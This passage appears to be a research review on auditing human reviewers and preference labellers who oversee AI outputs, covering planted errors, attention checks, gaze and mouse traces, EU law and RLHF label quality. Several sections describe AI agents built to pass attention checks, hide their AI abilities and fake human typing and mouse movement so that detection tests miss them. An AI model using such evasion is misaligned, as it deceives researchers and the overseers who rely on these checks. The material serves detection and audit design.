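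Resolving a defect also takes skill. In the coding study, beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57.1%. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. A trace can therefore seem to predict catches only because skilled people work differently, or because people spend longer on certain tasks. The fairest test compares people of similar skill on the same planted error.

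### Rare faults are easier to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Chen and Howe describe a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

The frequency of each kind of fault also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of the gap may be because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

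The prevalence of errors also affects behavioral traces such as reading time. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rarer, people look directly at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Two auditors could therefore record different reading times from equally diligent reviewers if one auditor planted more errors.

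Planting errors can reduce the effect, but mostly by making people readier to report a fault. Chen and Howe asked students to search noisy images for a faint letter T, which appeared in 4% of them. In one condition, two students searched each image independently. In the other, each image had one initial searcher, who also saw extra images that always contained a T, raising the overall rate to 44%. Students searched for an average of 22.8 seconds before deciding there was no T when they had the extra images, and 13.5 seconds when they didn't. With the extra images, they seemed to find more of the targets in the original images, but they probably raised more false alarms too, and there was only weak evidence that they were better at telling images with a T from those without. A second experiment with tumour-like shapes had a similar result.

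Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested the same idea on a commercial labelling platform. They asked 290 people to pick out cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images were gold items with feedback, and the rest were ordinary items, 20% of them cancerous. When 20% of the gold items were also cancerous, labellers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the ordinary items. When half of the gold items were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The ordinary items had not changed, so the choice of gold items affected how people labelled them.

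Adding more reviewers may not help if they share the same bias. Epping and colleagues reanalysed laboratory data in which individuals missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when 10% of cells were cancerous. A majority vote of seven people missed even more, because the typical voter was wrong about these cells more often than right.

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people whether dots on a scale from blue to purple were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more willing if they weren't. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both cases.

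People who review AI outputs often receive no feedback, so a red-team reviewer who sees fewer successful attacks might start to count milder responses as harmful. But the students who judged blood cells in the laboratory also received no feedback during the main trials, and still missed more cancerous cells when these were rare. The researchers had told them how common the cells were, which may have influenced them as feedback would.

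### How many errors to plant

An auditor who wants to know what share of faults a reviewer normally catches should keep planted errors rare and withhold feedback until the audit ends. If faults normally occur in 1% of outputs, planting them in 20% may change how the reviewer works, and the audit may then overstate the share they usually catch. A company that wants to keep reviewers alert has a reason to plant more errors and give feedback, but it should expect more false alarms.

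The planted errors must also resemble the faults reviewers need to catch. Chen and Howe describe a study in which frequently showing people one tool helped them find a rarer tool, but showing them a water bottle on 44% of trials did not help them find a gun. Planting spelling mistakes is therefore unlikely to keep reviewers alert to dangerous instructions.

Alertness can also fade quickly. In the coding study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

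When errors are planted rarely, measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes a long time. If a reviewer catches nine of ten planted errors, the exact 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 56% to 99.7%. Even catching all ten would not show that they miss fewer than 10% of errors, because someone who misses 10% has a 35% chance of catching ten in a row.

To rule out a miss rate of *m* or more at the 5% level, a reviewer has to catch *n* planted errors in a row, where (1 − *m*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For a 10% miss rate, 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, so the reviewer has to catch 29. The table also shows how many outputs they would have to review if 2% contained a planted error.

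| Miss rate to rule out | Catches needed in a row | Outputs reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |

This is a demanding test for an individual. A reviewer who misses only 2% of errors on average has a 44% chance of missing at least one in 29. The auditor could allow one miss, but would then need 46 planted errors to rule out a 10% miss rate. These figures assume the errors are equally hard to catch. If they aren't, a reviewer who happens to get easy ones could pass undeservedly.

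Ranking reviewers takes a different calculation, based on reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If a test has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that making it *k* times as long gives a reliability of *kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fit their airport data well. Initially, each screener had to be shown 93 projected threats for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, and 357 for 0.9, which is preferable if the score could affect someone's job.

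By the end of the four years, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 projected threats. The average hit rate had risen so much that most screeners scored about the same, which made them harder to tell apart. An auditor should therefore replace planted errors that almost everyone catches.

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a labeller would have to review about 3,450 outputs to see 100 planted errors. That would take about 690 hours at 12 minutes per output, the average for the preference comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*. Recommendations for crowd work call for fewer test questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, or 20 for 400 labels. But that rule came from work on combining workers' numerical estimates. A reviewer who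 caught 18 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

When labellers change often or each output takes a long time to review, an audit may only be able to measure labellers as a group. Planting one error for each of 300 labellers can show how well the workforce catches errors, but it can't identify which labellers are careless.

### What a catch rate leaves out

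A missed error does not show why the evaluator missed it. Testers who approved Anthropic's dangerous command may not have read it, may not have known what it would do, or may have decided that damage to a test environment didn't matter. Dissanayake and colleagues could partly distinguish such cases because they also recorded what participants asked the agent and which tests they ran. Some participants who missed silent defects made only generic checks that could not have revealed them, while others misread evidence of the defect, so the two groups would need different help.

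Reviewers may also reject an output because its tone is odd, without noticing the planted mistake, so counting every rejection as a catch can overstate how many errors they found. Asking them to mark the faulty passage would help, but it could also encourage them to search harder than usual.

Auditors can plant only the faults they think of. The radiologists who missed a large breast mass while searching for lung nodules could have scored well on a test with planted nodules. Similarly, a reviewer who catches every invented citation might overlook a response that reveals someone's home address.

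Artificial faults may also be easier to catch than real ones, even when software does the checking. An early version of Anthropic's automated check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so the gap may not be due to realism alone. Auditors could make the test more realistic by planting real faults that earlier reviewers missed and users later reported, though this leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

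## How measurement changes behaviour and how traces are faked

Volunteers in an eye-tracking study earn the same fee wherever they look, so they have little reason to fake attention. Labellers have more reason to do so if their pay depends on looking thorough. For instance, they can wait out a time threshold, which makes them look more careful without improving their labels. Blurring text or asking people to think aloud can change how even cooperative people work. People who know which traces are measured can also produce them deliberately or have software do it.

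### Learning to pass attention checks

Survey researchers often use attention checks, such as a sentence deep in the instructions that tells people to ignore the question and type a set phrase. In online surveys in 2013 and 2014, 95% of workers on Mechanical Turk passed one such check, compared with 39% of college students. On a new check with a similar layout, the rates were 96% and 26%. But when psychologists put the instruction in a short introduction, without a text box that might reveal the check, only 25.5% of the workers and 2.2% of the students passed. The workers still did better, so they probably read more carefully. The third check was harder for everyone, but the size of the drop suggests that many workers had learned what a check looks like.

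Experience may matter less than these figures imply. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, 81.2% of a standard sample of Mechanical Turk workers passed all four attention checks, compared with 78.6% of an inexperienced sample. Still, workers have plenty of chances to learn the checks, because many laboratories recruit from the same pool (Woike, 2019, *Upon Repeated Reflection*) and a worker may see a popular test question many times. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people share tips on getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale. If labellers did the same, a list of planted errors could circulate within days, and a previous owner might have earned an account's good record.

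Attention checks can also change what they are meant to measure. According to *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016), people who have just seen a check pay more attention and reason more systematically on later tasks. This may help a company that wants better labels, but an auditor who uses obvious checks will overestimate how carefully people normally work.

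### An agent that imitates a respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself. A language model chooses each answer to fit an invented person's age, education, politics and earlier answers. The agent passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 attempts. It also hid abilities that would have revealed it as an AI, declining 97.7% of requests for things like computer code or the text of the US Constitution. Completing a survey cost about $0.05, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

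The software that enters the answers waits for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse as a person might, and types one key at a time with typos and corrections. But Westwood bypassed this software in the main experiments to save time. The 99.8% therefore shows how well the agent answered questions, and the study gives no comparable figure for how often the simulated reading times and mouse movements would fool someone looking for fakes.

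Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than remaining on a platform that verifies devices and tracks each account over time. The objection is reasonable, although two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies research participants. It is less reassuring about labelling, because a real person with a genuine, long-standing account could hand individual tasks to an AI agent.

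The most informative study so far is *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). It tried 12 detection tests on several kinds of AI agent and on 211 people who were watched in person as they took the survey. Some of the tests were useless because people failed them too. The best one looked for unusually fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. It flagged every run by commercial agents with simple instructions and none of the 211 people.

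Agents were much harder to catch when their designers knew the tests. Independent experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all of them. Another expert, who had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that the tests never caught. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

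Zhang and colleagues consider such an agent too slow and expensive to make money from surveys. But at the same cost, it would break even on work that pays about $46 an hour, which could include labelling by doctors or lawyers. Labellers also use the same interface every day, so they can study it and practise on it. Unless the platform keeps changing its tests, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, this makes labellers more like the expert who knew the tests than the six who didn't.

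Researchers have also tried asking questions that people and models answer differently. *Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026) used 11 questions from research on cognitive biases, such as how many committees of two a group of ten people can form. The answers don't have to be correct, because a classifier scores how closely the whole set resembles a person's. The classifier would rank a random person as more human than a random run of Westwood's system about 98% of the time, but that system was not designed to imitate people's answers to these questions. A labeller could also answer the questions unaided at the start of a shift and then let a model do the labelling.

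Odd timing alone is weak evidence of a bot. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because its response times showed unusual patterns. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that such patterns do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the team accepted that their evidence was insufficient, but they still consider online studies vulnerable.

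### How many workers use language models

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. Later estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin looked for people who repeatedly copied and pasted text or admitted using AI (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Another study, funded by Prolific, used the company's own detector (covered in Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*). Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check it.

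| Source | Sign of AI use | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Repeated copying and pasting, or admitting it | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on Mechanical Turk |
| Study covered by Retraction Watch | Prolific's detector | Under 1% across 12 companies, about 16% on Mechanical Turk |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of the five best tests | 6.0% on Prolific, 41.0% on Mechanical Turk |

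All three found much more suspected AI use on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The 83.7% figure comes from only 49 responses, and about two fifths came from closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have produced many of them. Zhang and colleagues flagged 6.0% of people on Prolific, which is not significantly higher than the 2.4% they flagged among people who took part in person.

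The low figures for Prolific mostly concern agents that do the whole task. People who ask a chatbot for help are harder to detect and probably more common. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowd work. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, but some may not have been using a chatbot.

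None of these estimates covers preference labelling, where AI use could be even harder to detect. A labeller can photograph two responses, ask a chatbot which is better, and click on its choice without pasting or typing anything. Timing and click counts would be little help either. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372.0 for everyone else, but the difference was not significant, and they clicked about as often as the others. Only 67.4% of them correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer easily, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

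When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 Mechanical Turk workers, 29.4% still gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Another 13.7% of responses in that group had no keystroke record, which never happened in the other groups, so those workers may have tampered with the logging script. Auditors should treat a missing trace as a warning sign instead of excluding the item. Asking people not to use AI may work better than blocking pasting. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request were flagged, but only 4 of 50 were flagged without it, so the difference could be due to chance.

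### Which measures are cheapest to fake

The table ranks six measures by how hard they would be for a person to fake without help, starting with the easiest. The order is a judgement, because the available experiments tested surveys and did not directly compare how hard these measures are to fake.

| Measure | How a person could fake it | How software could help |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Leave the page open | Wait before submitting |
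| Scrolling | Scroll to the end | Scroll at a plausible speed |
| Mouse paths | Drag the cursor along the lines | Generate human-like movements |
| Gaze | Move the eyes along the lines without thinking about the words | Replace the camera feed or the recorded positions |
| Recall of content | Memorise a few likely details | Supply the answers |
| Planted errors | Learn to recognise them, or get a list from someone else | Find the errors |

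Labellers can fake time spent on an output with almost no effort, because they can do something else while they wait. Scrolling takes a few seconds of work, and opening a cited source takes one click, so verification sampling is also among the easiest measures to fake. Faking a mouse path by hand is slower because the cursor has to follow the text.

Gaze takes more effort to fake because the labeller has to keep looking at the text for as long as reading it would take. Faking therefore saves no time over reading, although a labeller whose mind wanders can still move their eyes along the text without understanding much of it. Software could fake the data more easily when the tracker is a webcam on the labeller's own computer than in a supervised laboratory.

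Recall is harder to fake because the labeller usually has to take in at least part of the text to answer unexpected questions about it. Detection of planted errors is the hardest to fake because a labeller who can't tell which errors were planted has to do the actual job of finding faults.

This order holds only for people working without AI. A language model can answer questions about a text in seconds, so recall becomes one of the easiest measures to fake if the labeller can consult a model during the test. Planted-error tests can become easy to fake too. Anthropic's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that testers in its coding study approved. A tester who forwarded every command to a similar tool would have looked far more careful than most other testers without reading anything.

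A caught error therefore shows only that someone or something examined the output. This may be enough if the company just wants to stop dangerous commands, but not if it is paying for human preferences or for a reviewer who might notice what an AI checker misses. To find out what the person can do, the auditor would need to run some tests in a supervised session without other software.

### The cost to the people watched

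Closer monitoring would not necessarily make overseers better at their jobs. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, found that monitoring increased stress and found no evidence that it improved performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, found slightly more stress and no overall gain in performance. Both results are averages over many kinds of monitoring, so they do not show how a gaze tracker would affect labellers. An earlier version of the first analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

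Telling evaluators how they are monitored makes faking easier, but an auditor can explain what data the platform collects without revealing which items are tests or what the thresholds are. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record internet addresses, typing, clicks and mouse movements, and described the study as one about attitudes to technology and survey participation. They also paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. Consent means less at work than in a study like this, because a labeller who refuses to be monitored may lose the job.

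Removing names from gaze or mouse data does not make it anonymous, because researchers have identified individuals by how they move their eyes and hands. Long, precise recordings reveal more than a few rough webcam estimates, but webcam video also shows the person's face and room. The same traces can reveal opinions, since Chang and colleagues used them to predict which response a worker preferred. A platform could reduce these risks by processing the video on the labeller's computer and keeping only a summary, such as the time spent on each paragraph. This would make it harder for the auditor to check whether the data had been faked.

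### What EU law allows

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions or the way someone types, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban should not cover recording which paragraph a labeller looked at, because that does not infer an emotion, but it would probably cover software that infers boredom or frustration from a labeller's face.

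Attention is harder to classify. In two examples, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow tracking students' eye movements during an online exam but prohibit using emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. An auditor would therefore be safer reporting that a labeller never looked at a paragraph than using software to score how engaged they seemed.

Even when tracking is legal, it can bring other duties. The EU AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, which could include a model that scores labellers from their traces. A simple rule that flags verdicts given in under 27 seconds probably would not count as an AI system.

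Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article does not set a minimum reading time or any other test of whether overseers examined an output.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 14 concerns oversight of systems in use, so it generally does not cover people who label preferences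 during training. It would cover someone who approves an agent's actions only if the agent is, or is part of, a high-risk system.

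## Auditing the people who label preferences for RLHF

EU law generally does not cover preference labelling, so the companies that buy labels decide how to check them. These companies control the labelling interface and collect hundreds of judgments from each labeller, which makes an audit fairly cheap. But most pairs of responses have no correct answer, so an auditor can't just count mistakes.

### Where missing scrutiny enters the pipeline

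Labellers read the instructions, see a pair of responses and choose one. The company may then combine several people's choices before training a reward model on the result. A lapse in reading the instructions, viewing the responses or choosing between them changes the labels. Combining the choices and training the model can pass the problem on or make it worse.

Labellers who skim the instructions may read every response closely and still apply the wrong standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each will label consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding.

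The damage from skimming responses is more predictable. The labellers in de Langis and colleagues' study tended to skip the ends of responses. Suppose one response cites an invented source in its last paragraph, and 90% of the labellers who read that paragraph choose the other response. Labellers who stop earlier see two equally good responses and split evenly. If half the labellers stop early, the group chooses the response without the invented source 70% of the time instead of 90%.

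Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. The table shows the share of labels that favour the sound response and, in brackets, the score gap a perfectly fitted reward model would learn. In the last column, the faulty response is also longer, and people who stop early choose it 60% of the time.

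| Labellers who stop before the fault | Early stoppers split evenly | Early stoppers lean towards the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (2.20) | 90% (2.20) |
| Half | 70% (0.85) | 65% (0.62) |
| 80% | 58% (0.32) | 50% (0) |
| All | 50% (0) | 40% (−0.41) |

Collecting more labels would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't move them back towards 90%. In the bottom right cell, the reward model learns to score the response with the invented source higher. Majority voting makes that case worse. If each of three labellers picks the sound response 40% of the time, their majority picks it 35% of the time. If each picks it 70% of the time, voting helps, and the majority picks it 78% of the time.

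### Checking labellers without an answer key

A company can't judge a labeller by the finished language model, because it trains the model on labels from many people, often mixed with AI-generated data. Liu and colleagues therefore compare two ways of estimating η, the share of pairs that a labeller judges carefully rather than at random.

One way to audit labellers is to have an expert label the same pairs. The labeller and the expert should agree with probability ½ + *c*η/2, where η measures how careful the labeller is, from 0 for someone flipping a coin to 1 for someone perfectly careful, and *c* measures how clear the pairs are and how closely the two people's tastes match. If careful labellers and experts each independently have a 70% chance of preferring the first response, *c* is 0.16. A perfectly careful labeller then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for someone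 flipping a coin.

Telling those two apart takes many checks. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest error that any test could achieve, even one given the true preference probabilities. On three of four preference datasets, it took 100 to 500 checked labels per person to reduce the error to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs were clear. To check someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company would have to pay experts to redo a few hundred of them, which could make it just as sensible to hire the experts to do the labelling.

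The alternative, self-consistency monitoring, shows labellers some of the same pairs twice. A labeller should repeat their choice with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ allows for careful people who change their minds. If δ is 0.02, a perfectly careful labeller repeats 99% of their choices, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats about 89%. Liu and colleagues prove that the best achievable error in estimating η shrinks in proportion to 1/(*c*√*n*) for *n* expert checks and 1/((1 − δ)√*n*) for *n* repeated pairs. By that scaling, matching the precision of a given number of repeated pairs would take about 38 times as many checks by the expert in the example.

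This advantage depends on careful people having stable opinions. If a careful labeller has a 70% chance of preferring the first response each time they see the same pair, they will agree with themselves only 58% of the time, which is no more often than they agree with the expert. Liu and colleagues tried several values of δ but did not measure it by asking people to label pairs twice.

The coin-flip assumption is also a problem here, because a labeller who always picks the longer response will repeat every choice and score as perfectly careful. Swapping the order of the two responses when the pair is shown again exposes labellers who always click on the left, but not those who follow a rule like this.

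### Tying pay to the checks

Liu and colleagues also study how to pay labellers when the company can't observe their effort. A binary contract pays a bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, such as 18 consistent answers out of 20. A linear contract pays a little more for each consistent answer. They compare both contracts with what the company would gain if it could see η directly.

With *n* checks, the shortfall from that benchmark shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the best binary contract and 1/*n* for the best linear one. No contract can improve on the 1/*n* rate. Going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the linear shortfall to about a quarter and the binary one to about 42%, if these long-run rates already hold at such small numbers. The binary contract does worse because, as the test becomes more precise, labellers can save effort by working closer to the threshold, where they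 can still lose the bonus through bad luck.

The proofs assume that labellers dislike risk, that more care takes more effort, and that effort is the only way to become more consistent. The last assumption is doubtful for preference labels, because a labeller could be consistent with almost no effort by always choosing the longer response, and would earn the full payment under either contract. A company that paid for consistency alone could therefore end up encouraging this shortcut.

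Golden questions are harder to pass with an arbitrary rule. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports an experiment in which 90 people on Prolific each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of them golden. Anyone who got both golden pairs right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the golden pairs looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

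| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden answers right | Accuracy, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated the two groups better, but with 45 people in each condition the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether offering it made people more careful.

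The researchers chose golden pairs for which a reward model predicted the better response with near certainty. This is cheap, and such models' predictions matched human labels more than 90% of the time on the clearest tenth of most datasets. But labellers may be able to judge such clear pairs from the opening lines alone. If a reward model has learned to score longer responses higher, it may also select pairs in which the longer response wins, so labellers who simply pick the longer response would pass.

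### Labels that may not be preferences

Even a careful reader may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue in a position paper that developers should establish whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which people give without holding any opinion, to genuine preferences.

To illustrate the spectrum, Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100. In each case, one person had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on different occasions.

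| Type of response | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Preference constructed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a better question |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
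| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

All 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The classification also depends partly on the content being rated. The researchers treated the ratings of the greeting as non-attitudes because they saw no plausible basis for a preference, but a labeller who had stopped paying attention could have given the same ratings.

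Four proposed diagnostics test whether a labeler's answers are consistent. An auditor can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, or compare a person's answers on different items that involve the same value. A trial of rewording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. On prompts that one researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. This result comes from only three pairs of prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often wording matters elsewhere.

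In the paper's most striking result, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority changed on 17 prompts when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when it drew only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts therefore changed whichever half the researchers kept, as one would expect for prompts near the line between harmful and harmless.

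A bigger problem is that the measure of inconsistency may count careful annotators as inconsistent. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. They did not use repeated items. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will have more variation, so filtering by this measure could remove some of the most discerning annotators.

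The less consistent half also rated prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average. The halves are equal in size, so filtering out the less consistent one would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points, not by 13.2 as the paper says.

There is also good reason to think that inconsistency often comes from the items being labelled. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between harm themes accounted for over four times as much variance in inconsistency as differences between annotators (0.036 against 0.008), and demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. That is a reason to review hard items before blaming annotators. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting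 labels by consistency improves the reward model.

### Shifts in the labeller's state

A labeller might also judge differently in the evening than in the morning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists drift over time among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that labellers under sustained stress, for instance from reading distressing material, come to prefer responses that immediately validate feelings and delay advice.

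They collected no data from labellers. Their evidence on working conditions comes mostly from content moderation, and they acknowledge that direct evidence about preference labelling is limited. They show how such a shift in labellers' choices would affect the reward model if it existed. If 20% of labels come from people in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a validating response by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that response rises by 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, the reward model would learn a gap of 0.12.

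Training the language model can magnify that gap. In the standard idealised formula, the odds of producing the favoured response rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20% and 15 points as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real values.

Shared working conditions would also make labellers less informative as a group. The loss is measured by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their judgements. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labellers provide as much information as 48 independent ones. Affected labellers may also agree with one another, in which case checks of agreement would miss the shift.

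Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would measure emotional style in three versions of an open model, but differences between the versions wouldn't show that labellers' stress caused them. A company with its own labelling records could test the idea more directly by checking whether the same labeller's choices change over a shift or after a run of distressing prompts.

### An audit of 10,000 labels

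Suppose 50 people each label 200 pairs, for 10,000 labels. The audit below gives each person another 20 repeated pairs and 10 pairs with a planted flaw, which adds 1,500 labels. At $0.50 per label, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' costing example, this adds $750 to a $5,000 job. No one has tested the whole design, and its thresholds are starting points that a company should adjust after a trial run.

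| Check | Amount per person | Rule for flagging a person | Careful people flagged | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time floor | All 200 pairs | More than 10 verdicts below the floor | 0.3% | Reading speeds are well studied, but not this rule |
| On-screen coverage | All 200 pairs | None | – | Untested for preference labels |
| Repeated pairs | 20 | 7 or more changed choices | 0.2% | Tried on ratings, not on this rule |
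| Mouse-revealed text | 10 of the 200 | None | – | De Langis and colleagues used it for 3,000 labels |
| Recall of late passages | 10 of the 200 | 5 or fewer correct answers | 1.0% | De Langis and colleagues suggest such questions but did not test them |
| Flaws planted near the end | 10 | None | – | Tried for code and images, not for preference pairs |

The time floor is response-time effort with a threshold of 800 words a minute, or 27 seconds for a 356-word pair. The false-flag rate assumes that a careful person has good reason to decide that fast on 2% of pairs, perhaps because one response is in the wrong language. The rule would catch about 99% of people who rush 10% of their pairs. On-screen coverage records whether the end of each response appeared on the screen. A missed ending shouldn't trigger a flag by itself, because people can reasonably stop reading a clearly bad response.

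Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated pairs per person, with at least 20 other items between the two showings of each pair. The auditor should also swap the order of the responses the second time. The false-flag rate of 0.2% assumes that careful people repeat 90% of their choices. If the pairs are close and careful people repeat only 75%, the same rule flags 21% of careful people. The auditor should therefore repeat fairly clear pairs and check how often other people change their minds on them. The rule flags 94% of people who flip a coin on every pair, but only 39% of those who flip a coin on half the pairs.

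Repeated pairs can also reveal a shift in labellers' state if each person sees every repeated pair early in one session and late in another. Half the pairs should appear early first and half late first, so that familiarity isn't mistaken for fatigue. Suppose that labellers change their choice on 100 of 1,000 repeated pairs. If they choose the longer response late in a session on at least 61 of those 100, chance is an unlikely explanation. At 61, the net shift would be only about 2 percentage points across all the repeated pairs. The estimate would be less certain if labellers shared working conditions.

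Mouse-revealed trials and recall questions should use different pairs and come in the last session, because both can change how people read afterwards. Ten mouse-revealed pairs are too few to judge one person, but 500 across the group can show how often labellers leave endings unread. If that happens in 30% of trials, and trials by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Other labellers should judge the same pairs without the blur, so that the auditor can see whether it affects which response people choose.

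Each recall question has four options and appears after the labeler has given a verdict and can no longer see the text. The false-flag rate is based on the assumption that careful readers answer 85% of the questions correctly, which the auditor should check with people who have just read the responses aloud. Someone who guesses every answer has a 98% chance of being flagged, compared with about 50% for someone who takes in half of the endings.

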